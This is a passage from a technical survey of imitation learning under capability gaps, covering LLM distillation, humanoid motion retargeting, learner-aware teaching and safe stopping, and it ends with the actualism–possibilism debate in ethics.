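Some developers use distillation as early as pre-training. The student then learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token that came next. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters this way, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*.

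They fitted a formula for the student's loss L_S:

L_S = L_T + m(L_T, L̃_S) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens the student was trained on, and L̃_S is the loss it would have reached by learning from the text alone. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The part after the plus sign is how far the student falls short of the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, but its multiplier m grows as the teacher gets better, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

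A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how this produces a best teacher. Suppose that one student's loss, L_S, depends on its teacher's loss, L_T, as L_S = L_T + 20/L_T⁴. A teacher with a loss of 3.0 gives a student loss of 3.25, and one with a loss of 2.4 gives 3.00. But a teacher with a loss of 2.0 gives 3.25 again, because the gap between student and teacher grows by more than the teacher's loss falls.

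*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's size and training affected the student's performance only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore be as hard to imitate as a large one trained briefly. They describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning capacity, which includes both the policies a model can represent and how well it can be optimised.

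In the same experiments, some students predicted text better than their teachers did. The formula fits the data to within about 1%, but it can't represent this result because everything after the plus sign is positive. Distillation beat ordinary training when a teacher was already available and the amount of text was modest, but ordinary training always caught up with enough text or computation. If a developer would have to train a teacher for only one student, it is better to spend that computation on the student. These results concern prediction of web text, so they don't directly show which teacher produces the best solver of mathematics problems.

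### Grading the student's own text

In all these cases the student trains on text that someone else chose. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) found that most earlier work ran in this one direction, with no feedback on what the student itself wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes and the teacher grades. The idea is close to DAgger's, and it runs as follows:

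1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads it and, at each token, computes how likely it would have been to write that token itself.
3. Training makes tokens more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.
4. The student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

*Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual score for a token as

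A_t = ln q(y_t) − ln p(y_t),

where q is the teacher's probability for the token y_t, p is the student's, and both take account of everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher gives it 50%, the score is 1.6.

Training on the teacher's text, like other behaviour cloning, minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student (*forward KL*). On-policy distillation normally minimises the divergence from student to teacher (*reverse KL*), which is large when the student writes what the teacher wouldn't.

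The two objectives have the same minimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but their minima can be far apart for a small student. In an invented example, a teacher solves a problem by a long derivation 69.9% of the time and by a short calculation 30% of the time, and writes nonsense the remaining 0.1%. Both methods give the right answer. The student can always do the short calculation, but it finishes the long derivation only one time in five and otherwise ends in nonsense. The student can choose only how often to start the long derivation.

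| Training minimises | Starts the long derivation | Right answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 70% | 44% | 1.12 | 3.32 |
| Reverse KL | 2% | 98% | 3.25 | 1.18 |

Forward KL trains the student to keep attempting what the teacher usually does, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour that it can carry out. Reverse KL also makes the student's answers less varied, as it almost stops attempting the long derivation and so gets little practice at it.

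Minimising reverse KL does not always produce good behaviour. Christiano's block-stacking robot minimised it by dropping every pile, because the human's failures were the only human behaviour the robot could reproduce. The student does well here because the teacher sometimes uses a good method that the student can also use. If the teacher always wrote long derivations, the student would have no such method to imitate.

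The 2% also depends on penalizing the choice of method for the nonsense that comes later. The token score above doesn't do this, since it depends only on the teacher's and student's probabilities for that one token. When the student chooses a method, the score would push it towards the teacher's 70%. This repeats the mistake of sending the walker onto the ledge because the expert would manage the rest. Grading the later tokens may still make the student steadier, though.

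*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves on-policy distillation into a stage before fine-tuning. It instead aims for the highest total score over the whole continuation, so a later failure can in principle count against the first step.

### Gains, costs and the pull of style

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as Schulman's talk, lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among recent models trained with new forms of distillation. One obstacle is the amount of computation that on-policy distillation requires. In ordinary distillation, a developer can compute the teacher's probabilities for a fixed text once and store them for many students. In on-policy distillation, the student generates new text every round, and the teacher has to process all of it. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that processing a token takes a model roughly a third of the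 computation of training on it. A teacher 30 times the student's size would therefore use about ten times as much computation as the student's training, not counting the computation the student uses to generate the text.

Many commercial models also don't reveal their probabilities. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how to grade the student's responses using only text from such a teacher.

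Even with full access, much of the grading may concern style rather than substance. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, the teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly about style tokens as about mathematical tokens. Much of the training signal in ordinary on-policy distillation therefore pushes the student to sound like the teacher. Li and colleagues' small students and the ChatGPT copies also learned a great deal of style.

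Fang and colleagues' remedy is to base the size of each correction on the student rather than the teacher. They compare the student with its base model to find which tokens its later training taught it to prefer. They strengthen or weaken those preferences only where the teacher's grade points the same way, and they recompute the preferences every round. In five pairings with Qwen3 students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. One of these students was in the size range that had trouble with long solutions, and changing the method improved its accuracy by more than most of the differences between teachers in Li and colleagues' table.

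Grading the student's text doesn't solve the problem of missing facts. A teacher model that can correctly name the Han Solo film, "Solo", will give a low score to a wrong title, but also to "I don't know", because it would never give that answer itself.

### A model as its own teacher

A teacher can have the same capacity as its student if it is the same model given extra information. In *self-distillation*, a developer gives the model feedback on its answer, such as a note on where a calculation went wrong, and uses the resulting probabilities to grade the same model without the feedback.

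*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this passive when the informed version never learns to use the feedback better. Its method instead alternates between training the informed and uninformed versions. The informed version first learns to produce high-reward responses while staying close to a reference model. The uninformed version then learns to match it by minimising the reverse KL. A2D similarly adjusted a privileged expert while the learner trained.

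The informed version may pass on more than the feedback. If the note corrects one figure but the teacher also tends to use bullet points, the student will learn both. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports this problem, and also finds that much of the feedback goes unused because the student's own text never reaches the places where it would help. Its method treats the feedback as evidence for or against each next token, which separates the feedback's effect from the teacher's existing preferences. It also trains on text from both versions, using a measure that combines the two directions of KL divergence. The method did better than the usual recipe on tests of knowledge and multi-step tasks.

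When the teacher is the same network as the student but also sees a note, the two have the same capacity but different knowledge. A note such as "you forgot to carry the one" points to something the student could have noticed, and may well help it with the next sum. If the note supplies a date the student never learned, the teacher will state the date confidently. The student can copy that only by memorising the date or by learning to sound confident, as when it trains on a person's answers to questions it can't answer.

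## Changing the demonstration to fit the learner, or stopping short

The methods so far mostly take the expert's behaviour as given and change how the learner trains on it. A trainer can also edit the demonstrations or ask the expert to act differently. If that fails, the learner can stop when it can no longer follow the expert.

### Fitting human motion to a robot

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn called the difficulty of copying across different bodies the *correspondence problem*. The learner has to find actions for its own body that lead to situations, movements or effects corresponding to the expert's, and someone has to decide which of these should correspond. If a short-armed robot watches a person pick up a cup and copies the person's shoulder and elbow angles, its hand stops short of the cup, so it has to use different angles to put its hand where the person's hand went.

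Converting movements recorded from one body into movements for another is called *motion retargeting*. He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, describe H2O, a system that lets a person in front of a camera control a full-sized humanoid robot. They started with about 13,000 sequences from AMASS, a collection of human motion capture, and used them as follows:

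1. Adjust the proportions of a standard computer model of the human body until 12 of its joints are as close as possible to the robot's in a shared rest pose.
2. Replay each recorded motion on the adjusted body, and find the robot pose that brings the robot's 12 joints closest to it at each moment.
3. Discard unsafe motions, such as sitting on the ground, by simple rules. About 10,000 sequences remain.
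4. In a simulator, train one policy to follow all of these, giving it exact information about every part of the robot's body. Discard the sequences it can't follow, which leaves about 8,500.
5. Train the policy that will run on the real robot, using only information the robot will have. Vary the friction, weights and delays in the simulator so that the policy can cope with real conditions.

The robot stands with its feet far apart, so without step 1, matching a person's foot positions turned its toes inwards and made it unstable. In step 2, He and colleagues matched positions rather than joint angles so that the hands and feet would end up in the right places. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) supports this choice. Its method's success rate in following test motions fell from 92.8% to 85.7% without the part of the training that keeps the hands and feet consistent.

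*OmniH2O* (2024) added dexterous hands and control by virtual-reality headset or spoken instruction. *ASAP* (2025) addresses a further mismatch, between simulated and real-world physics.

### How much filtering helps

He and colleagues tested their system with and without step 4, which removes the hardest motions from training. When tested on all 10,000 original sequences, the policy trained on the remaining 8,500 could follow 72.5%, while one trained on all 10,000 could follow 67.9%. He and colleagues suggest that training a policy on motions it can't perform wastes effort. Having less data didn't help in itself, since a policy trained on a random tenth of the filtered set could follow only 61.3%.

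In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect when they filtered Humanoid-X, a collection of motions that software had estimated from internet videos. They counted a run as a failure if the robot strayed more than 15 centimetres from the motion, whereas He et al. had allowed half a metre.

| What the filter checks | Hours of motion left | Success on held-out PHUMA clips | Success on new videos |
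| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 231 | 50.6% | 39.1% |
| Jerkiness | 141 | 83.0% | 77.6% |
| Foot contact | 123 | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Height | 136 | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| Balance | 110 | 81.3% | 74.8% |
| All four | 62 | 87.0% | 79.6% |

The PHUMA clips came from a collection that Lee and colleagues had already filtered, so the new videos are the fairer test. Any one filter provides most of the improvement on those videos, and using all four beats the best single filter by only 1.4 points.

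Many of the clips these filters remove are bad recordings. The software may place a person above the floor, or show someone sitting on a chair that isn't in the data. Deleting such clips fixes a flawed demonstration, which is a different problem from an expert whose real movements are beyond the robot. Motion capture is more accurate, so H2O's gain of 4.6 points is probably a better guide to the value of dropping movements the robot can't perform. Some of that gain may still come from removing errors, because retargeting also introduces them. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) found that policies have much more trouble learning a motion if the feet sink into the ground, the body passes through itself or the joints suddenly jump.

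*Imitating What Works* (2026) also shows how the two problems can be confused. Its method learns tasks such as pouring and stirring from human videos, and discards a recorded movement if a simulated robot fails at it with every grasp. This removed three to six of the 50 recordings for each of four tasks, mostly because motion blur or a hidden object had spoiled the tracking. *Movens-Zero* (2026) separates the problems by checking first whether the human motion is physically sound and then whether the robot's controller can carry out the converted version.

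A filter can also reject motions the robot could learn. When the policy in step 4 fails to follow a motion, the robot may be incapable of it, or the training may have failed to teach it. Lee and colleagues warn that filters of this kind may reject feasible motions of an unfamiliar type. In 2021, Zhangjie Cao and co-authors proposed a less drastic method, which gives each demonstration a *feasibility score* based on how closely the learner can follow it with its own body. The learner gives more weight to demonstrations with higher scores.

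Motions are worth selecting for more than feasibility. Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LIMMT*, selected less than 3% of AMASS for feasibility, variety and complexity, and got better tracking than with the whole collection. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) reduced 31,878 motions to 20,000. It repaired thousands of motions with sudden joint jumps, and the last 4,821 it removed were redundant rather than infeasible.

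Li, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrack*, rewrite infeasible motions instead of discarding them. A policy with full information tries to follow each motion in a simulator that enforces the robot's real torque limits. The simulated robot's resulting motion becomes the new demonstration, which a second policy learns to follow using only the robot's own sensors. The rewritten motions no longer float above the ground or sink into it, though they depart somewhat from the original poses. The system followed motions more accurately than earlier systems, especially fast motions and those with a lot of contact. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much the rewriting contributed.

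All these methods still aim for the closest copy. If the demonstration is a dunk, they don't represent the goal of getting the ball through the hoop. Retargeting therefore works better for dancing, where the movement itself matters, or remote control, where a person is watching and can correct it, than for tasks where only the result counts.

### Teachers who allow for the learner's limits

Filtering can only select from what the expert has already done. If an expert walker always takes a ledge that the learner can't cross, filtering out those crossings leaves the learner with nothing to copy. The learner needs an expert who will deliberately take the safe road.

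In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) study teachers who adapt their demonstrations to the learner. In one example, an agent collects objects on a grid, and each object reappears as soon as the agent takes it. A star is worth 1 and a plus is worth 0.9, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner must keep its chance of being near a green marker to 10% or less, and there are green markers near the stars. The same mathematics applies whether the learner cannot or will not copy the teacher. In another example, a robot demonstrates how to cook roast chicken to a vegetarian.

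In a simplified version, travelling takes no time and the learner can spend at most a tenth of its time at the stars. The teacher demonstrates the best policy, which collects only stars. The learner matches the teacher's totals as closely as it can, so it spends a tenth of its time at the stars and, like the teacher, collects no pluses. It earns 0.10 per step. If the teacher had spent a tenth of its time at the stars and the rest at the pluses, the learner could have matched that and earned 0.91 per step.

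Tschiatschek and colleagues give a formula for the gain from adapting the demonstration in this way, assuming that the teacher can convey its totals exactly:

max_{μ ∈ Ω} w · μ − w · Proj_Ω(μ(π*)).

Here w lists the true reward weights, Ω is the set of feature totals the learner can reach within its limits, and π* is the best policy for an agent with no such limits. Proj_Ω gives the point in Ω nearest to the feature totals of π*, which is where the learner ends up if the teacher demonstrates π*. The gain in the simplified example is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. The gain is never negative, because the learner can reach the nearest point, and it is zero if the learner can match π*.

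In their simulations, a learner that avoided the markers nearest the stars earned 0.01 points with a teacher who ignored its limits and 7.20 with one who allowed for them. The most restricted learner earned 0.00 and 1.30, respectively. A learner with no limits earned about 8 points with either teacher. The researchers had placed markers right beside the most valuable objects, so the difference would presumably be smaller in most tasks.

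A teacher who doesn't know the learner's limits can discover them by watching it try. In the simplified example, the teacher shows only stars and sees the learner collect stars a tenth of the time. If the learner could have collected more, it would have come closer to the demonstration, so the teacher can rule out any higher share of stars. In the second round, the teacher shows the best remaining option, a tenth stars and nine-tenths pluses, and the learner matches it. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best the learner can do. But with m linear limits and d reward features, the number of rounds can be of order m^d.

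In their other procedure, which is more like ordinary coaching, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than the learner's last attempt. The learner improves in every round where the teacher can find such a demonstration. In simulation, both procedures did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the learner's limits from the start.

The learner may also be unable to see what the reward depends on. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent must move left or right at every step, so the best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two cells. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. Going to the left-hand end and alternating there looks the same to this learner, although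 it averages −0.75 a step in the long run instead of 0.75.

The teacher can reduce the danger by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right, for an average of 0.25. If the learner mistakes this for the mirror image, it gets −0.25. Haug and colleagues therefore call alternating the better lesson in the worst case. A learner that picked between the two possibilities at random would average zero after either lesson, so alternating is better only if the worst case is what matters.

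They measure the problem by the *teaching risk*. Let A be the matrix that turns the true features into what the learner observes, and scale w to length 1. Then

ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

Each v is a difference in behaviour that the learner can't see, and ρ is the largest difference in reward that a v of length 1 can make. If the learner matches the teacher to within ε in the features it observes, its true reward is within ε/σ + ρD of the teacher's. Here σ is the smallest factor by which A scales the length of a difference the learner does see, and D is the greatest distance between any two policies' feature totals.

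In the five-cell example ρ is 1, the highest possible value. Adding a sensor that detects the right-hand cell lowers it to 0.77, and the learner can then copy the best policy perfectly. The bound is quite pessimistic here, as Haug and colleagues also found in larger simulations. Their algorithm changes the learner rather than the demonstration. It repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces ρ most, then lets the learner train. This did consistently better than adding features at random.

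These teachers must know the true reward, and those who also know the learner's limits in advance effectively solve the learner's problem before demonstrating the answer. An engineer who could do that might install the solution directly. Demonstration is more useful when the teacher can perform a task well but can't write down what makes the performance good.

### Meeting the machine halfway

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay by Christiano, requires only that a human can perform the task. It is a fuller version of his answer to the video game in which the human stops collecting stars. There are three players: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the machine in training; and Eva, another program that learns to tell them apart. They repeat the following game:

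1. Hugh performs the task in whatever way makes him look most like Arthur.
2. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, without knowing anything else about the task.
3. Eva guesses which performance was whose, and all three adjust.

Hugh always completes the task, so if Eva can recognise failure, Arthur must succeed to pass for Hugh, and nobody has to define success formally. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would stack slowly and the robot could match him.

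Christiano hopes this will be safer than training a machine to maximise a score. Arthur is only trying to win a guessing game, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve things in the world. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva could treat a catastrophic action as a sign that it came from Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it.

The scheme can teach Arthur any task that the *intersection* of Hugh and Arthur can perform. The intersection can perform a task, relative to Eva, if Hugh and Arthur can each do it in a way that Eva can't distinguish from the other's. It can't perform the task if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two groups, "Hugh" and "Arthur", so that neither player can learn any method in the other's group.

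This can leave out things that both of them do easily. Suppose Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but Eva labels walking "Hugh" and crawling "Arthur", so their intersection includes neither. Eva will identify Arthur whether it crawls or lies still, so training gives it no reason to cross. If Eva saw only whether each player reached the other side, Arthur could crawl, but Eva would no longer check how it got there, and that check was part of what made the scheme seem safe.

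Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback, making Eva's reasoning transparent or training Eva to explain itself. To save human labour, the system could act on most of Arthur's decisions immediately and pause on a few. During each pause, Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which of the two actions was Hugh's.

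Tschiatschek and colleagues' adaptive teacher also adjusts to a learner with unknown limits, but it has a reward function and is supported by some proofs. Christiano's scheme is an untested proposal, and it can't take Arthur beyond what Hugh can do. Christiano would need a further process for that, and he is unsure how often it would work.

### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

If nobody can give the learner a demonstration it can follow, it may still be able to stop. Goel and colleagues study a learner that has two sets of recordings of the same expert. The recordings from the training environment include the expert's actions, but those from the test environment show only the situations, as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering. The learner has to produce a policy and a rule for stopping. In the test environment, it should do almost as well as the expert up to the point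 where it stops (*soundness*). It should also rarely stop in the training environment (*completeness*), which rules out a learner that is sound only because it always stops immediately.

For deterministic policies, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works like this:

1. Keep every policy in the class that agrees with all the recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of these to act.
3. Use the test recordings to select a small group of the others as *validators*.
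4. Follow the chosen policy for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

If the expert is realizable, its policy is among those kept in step 1, so stopping whenever any of them disagreed would always be sound, but the learner might hardly ever act. A small group of validators is enough because of a symmetry. If nine validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, then on any given run the further policy has at most a one in ten chance of being the first of the ten to disagree with the policy in charge. Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a way of choosing validators that works for every policy kept in step 1, including the expert's.

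With m demonstrations and n test recordings, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate in training ≤ 2Z/m, and

extra cost in testing ≤ C(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ). C is the greatest possible cost of a run, and η is a tolerance that the trainer chooses. These bounds leave out a computational error that the trainer can make as small as desired. The length of the task doesn't appear, except through C and the size of the policy class. With a million policies, δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and 100,000 recordings of each kind, the learner stops in at most 3.9% of training runs, and its extra cost in testing is at most 22% of C. The theorem doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the test environment. If conditions there are very different, it may stop almost immediately.

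When the expert is outside the policy class, every policy in the class may disagree with some of the recordings. Goel and colleagues then choose the policy that departs from the expert in the fewest training runs. They also allow validators that disagree with some of the recordings, but penalise those validators. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a run, in whichever environment is worse. Even with unlimited data, the bounds on the stopping rate and on the extra cost (as a share of C) are of order √Δ. If Δ is 1%, both bounds are 21% with ten validators and a penalty weight of 10.

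This is useful for a learner that can nearly always do what the expert does. A short-armed robot that has to move differently in every run has a Δ of 1, so the bounds guarantee nothing about it. Goel and colleagues also don't give an efficient way to run the misspecified version, which they leave to future work.

They tested a simplified version of the method on a simulated lunar lander that was trained in still air and then tested in wind with a harder initial push. The learner could stop and hand control to the expert. With a suitable threshold, it rarely did so in still air but often did in the wind, and the total penalty was well below that of a learner that never stopped. But the expert did the flying after each handover, and both used the same craft. The test therefore shows that the method can detect changed conditions, but not how it would handle a learner with a weaker body.

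The rule might not trigger when the learner's body is weaker than the expert's. The validators compare the actions different policies would choose, but don't check whether the learner can carry them out. On the ledge, the policies could all choose the same action at every step while the learner slips on one step in ten.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A language model can say "I don't know" at any point, but a robot can't safely stop halfway through a backflip. Goel and colleagues partly address this by bounding how badly the whole run can go when an expert takes over, so that a car can't score well by handing back control just as it leaves the road. Without an expert to take over, their measure excludes everything that happens after the stop. A robot on its own would need to consider, before it jumps, whether it can finish the backflip.

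## Actualism and possibilism, or the best one could do and the best one would do

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about people who could finish what they start but wouldn't. Possibilists judge such a person's next step by what she could do afterwards, and actualists judge it by what she would do.

### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student who will soon give a paper as a job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to review it. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate could write the review, but if she agreed, she would later choose not to. Should she agree?

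Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, introduced the example in 1978. This version follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Most of the arguments depend only on the order of the three outcomes, but some are easier to follow with invented scores of 100, 60 and 0.

Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the course worth 100, which she could take. Actualists say that she ought to decline, because declining would lead to 60 and agreeing would lead to 0. In their simplest forms, the two views are:

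- Possibilism: an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then, and it is part of the best series of acts she can perform from then until the last time she can act.
- Actualism: an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then, and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did any alternative.

An actualist can grant that Procrastinate could agree to write the review and then write it, and still deny that this settles whether she should agree. Both definitions concern *objective* obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including any the agent doesn't know, rather than *subjective* obligations, which depend on her beliefs or evidence.

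### From a puzzle about utilitarianism

The debate grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. He combined two principles. The first is that if somebody ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B. The second, which he took every utilitarian to accept, is that somebody ought to do an act if and only if it would produce a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative.

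Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm day is to open the window and shut the door. The first principle implies that he ought to open the window and that he ought to shut the door. The second then implies that each of these acts does more good than the other.

Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if one can't do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal replied by attaching a time to each act, so that the teacher compares opening the window only with other things he could do at that moment. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best course of action available. This makes them the earliest defenders of possibilism, though they didn't use the word.

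Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that attaching times wasn't enough. In his example, it would be best for Tom to drive to campus and teach, and second best to lend his car to a couple who want to go on a date. But if Tom drove to campus, he would skip the class, which is the worst outcome. Driving to campus is part of the best plan, yet it would do less good than lending the car. Procrastinate's choice has the same structure.

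In 1976 Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel separately worked out the first versions of actualism, and in 1978 Patricia Greenspan answered Goldman with a defence of possibilism. Goldman had noticed that the simple definition above gives conflicting obligations if we apply it to whole courses of action as well as to single acts. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review, since that would lead to 100, but she also ought to decline, and she can't do both. Goldman's solution was to choose first among the acts available immediately, and then among those that could follow the chosen act. Under this rule, Procrastinate ought to decline, and she has no obligation to follow any course of action that begins with agreeing.

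Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) accepted both verdicts instead. They argued that what one ought to do depends on the options being considered. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review when the options are whole courses of action, but she ought to decline when the options are only what she can do right now. The obligation to decline holds only because she would not write the review if she agreed. If she did agree and write it, she would have no obligation to decline, so she can still avoid breaking any obligation.

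Jackson and Pargetter had to give up Castañeda's first principle, since they hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review but deny that she ought to agree. Their view also gives odd results when somebody groups the options badly. Suppose a man's options, from best to worst, are going to work, gambling at home and killing someone at home. If he didn't gamble, he would kill. If we compare only gambling and not gambling, their view implies that he ought to gamble, although he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that out of all three options he ought to go to work. That seems right, but he still needs to know which set of options to use.

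### The case against possibilism

The main objection to possibilism is that someone who does what it requires now may bring about the worst outcome. Timmerman gives an example in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*. Sally has $500. If she buys a concert ticket today, the profit will save two lives. If she keeps the money, she could give it to a charity tomorrow and save three. But whatever she intends today, she would spend it tomorrow on a ticket to the same concert, when the purchase would no longer save anyone. Possibilists say she ought to keep the money, although two people will die as a result and nobody will gain. Timmerman points out that the verdict would be the same if she had to choose between saving a billion lives today and a billion and one tomorrow.

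Possibilists can object that nobody told Sally to keep the money and go to the concert. On their view, she ought to keep the money and give it away, and the bad outcome comes from doing only half of that. But possibilists accept Castañeda's first principle, so they also hold that she ought to keep the money, which is the only part of the plan she can carry out today.

Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Sally's unconditional obligation is to do the best she can, which means keeping the money and giving it away tomorrow. She may also have a conditional obligation: given that she won't give the money away, she ought to buy the ticket today. So possibilists can say something sensible to people who are going to fail. But Sally has to choose today, and the distinction doesn't determine which obligation she should act on. If she should act on the conditional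 one, possibilists and actualists recommend the same act.

A related objection is that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise her to decline. Fred Feldman agrees that the friend should say this but denies that it would be true. In Feldman's example, a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, so we should tell him to turn left. The example shows that the best advice can be false, but it depends on a listener who disobeys, and Procrastinate might well take her friend's advice. A possibilist has to add that Procrastinate, unlike the friend, controls whether the review gets written.

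Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a choice that affects only the person making it. Smith is a little afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought one, she wouldn't board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, and argues that moral choices should work the same way. Zimmerman agrees that both kinds of choice should work the same way, but says that what matters in both is what the person can control. His view is consistent, but it means that Smith ought to buy a ticket she won't use. The example is useful because it involves no wrongdoing that an actualist could be suspected of excusing.

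### The case against actualism

In other cases, possibilists accuse actualists of making excuses. In the original version of Sally's story, buying the ticket today saves nobody. If she kept her $500, she could save three lives tomorrow, but she would go to the concert instead. Since the outcome would be the same either way, actualists can't object if she buys the ticket today, and after that she no longer has the money to give. So she never has a duty to save the three people, even though she could easily have done it, and the only reason is that she is selfish.

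Timmerman makes the problem worse by supposing that the three people would die more painfully if she bought the ticket tomorrow. Actualists must then say that she ought to buy it today. If she buys it then for the right reasons, she would seem to deserve no criticism.

In another example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualists must apparently say that he ought to kill one today. This is repellent, but perhaps partly because many people think it wrong to kill one person even to stop somebody else from killing ten, which has little to do with actualism. Philosophers in this debate usually assume that one should bring about the best outcome, mainly to keep the examples simple. An actualist who thinks there are limits on what one may do to bring about good outcomes could say that the murderer shouldn't kill today,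 whatever he would do tomorrow. Sally's story is harder to explain away, since she only buys a ticket.

Actualists reply that ignoring what people would do is worse. If Procrastinate agrees, she could go on to take the best course open to her, but she would actually take the worst. Jackson and Pargetter can add that she still ought to agree and write the review, so her character doesn't release her from the obligation to do both. Goldman's 1976 version doesn't allow this answer.

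Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Andy could spend this evening reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity, or playing video games. He could give his spare income to charity tomorrow either way, and if he did, the two evenings would be equally good. But Andy is rather apathetic and would give the money only if he had read Singer first. Possibilists have to say that he may play video games, while actualists say that he ought to read, because that would lead him to give. Possibilists usually demand more of people with bad character, but actualists demand more when somebody has to work on himself now to behave well later, so we can't choose between the views by asking which is stricter with such people.

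### Securitism

In her 1978 essay, Goldman found a problem that arises even when a person's acts are all simultaneous. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt the traffic, though it would disrupt it less if she also accelerated. She is going to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she is changing lanes, it seems that she should accelerate, and given that she isn't accelerating, it seems that she should stay in her lane. But if she followed both recommendations, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck.

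Goldman concluded that when we work out what someone should do now, we shouldn't treat anything else she is freely doing now as fixed. *Securitists* build on this idea by treating as fixed only the parts of a person's future that she can't presently control. Roughly, they hold that she ought to take the best course of action that is *securable* for her, meaning that she could form some intention now that would lead her to carry it out.

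Under securitism, whether Procrastinate ought to agree to write the review depends on why she would fail to write it. If no intention she could form today would get it written, she ought to decline. But if she would fail only because she would agree in bad faith, already meaning to break her promise, and a sincere decision today would get the review written, she ought to agree and write it. Under Goldman's earlier view she ought to decline in both cases, so securitism at least prevents people from escaping a duty just by intending to behave badly.

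Douglas Portmore (2011) adds that the attitudes behind the course of action must be permissible. Suppose that at 2 pm, a man could ensure that he will eat a healthy dinner only by adopting the irrational belief that his life depends on it. Portmore doesn't count the dinner as securable, since the man has no duty to hold an irrational belief.

This doesn't help with Sally, because Timmerman designed the example so that nothing she intends today would make her give the money away tomorrow. Securitists therefore have to let her buy the ticket too. Timmerman and Cohen say in *Actualism and possibilism* that securitism faces the same problems as actualism.

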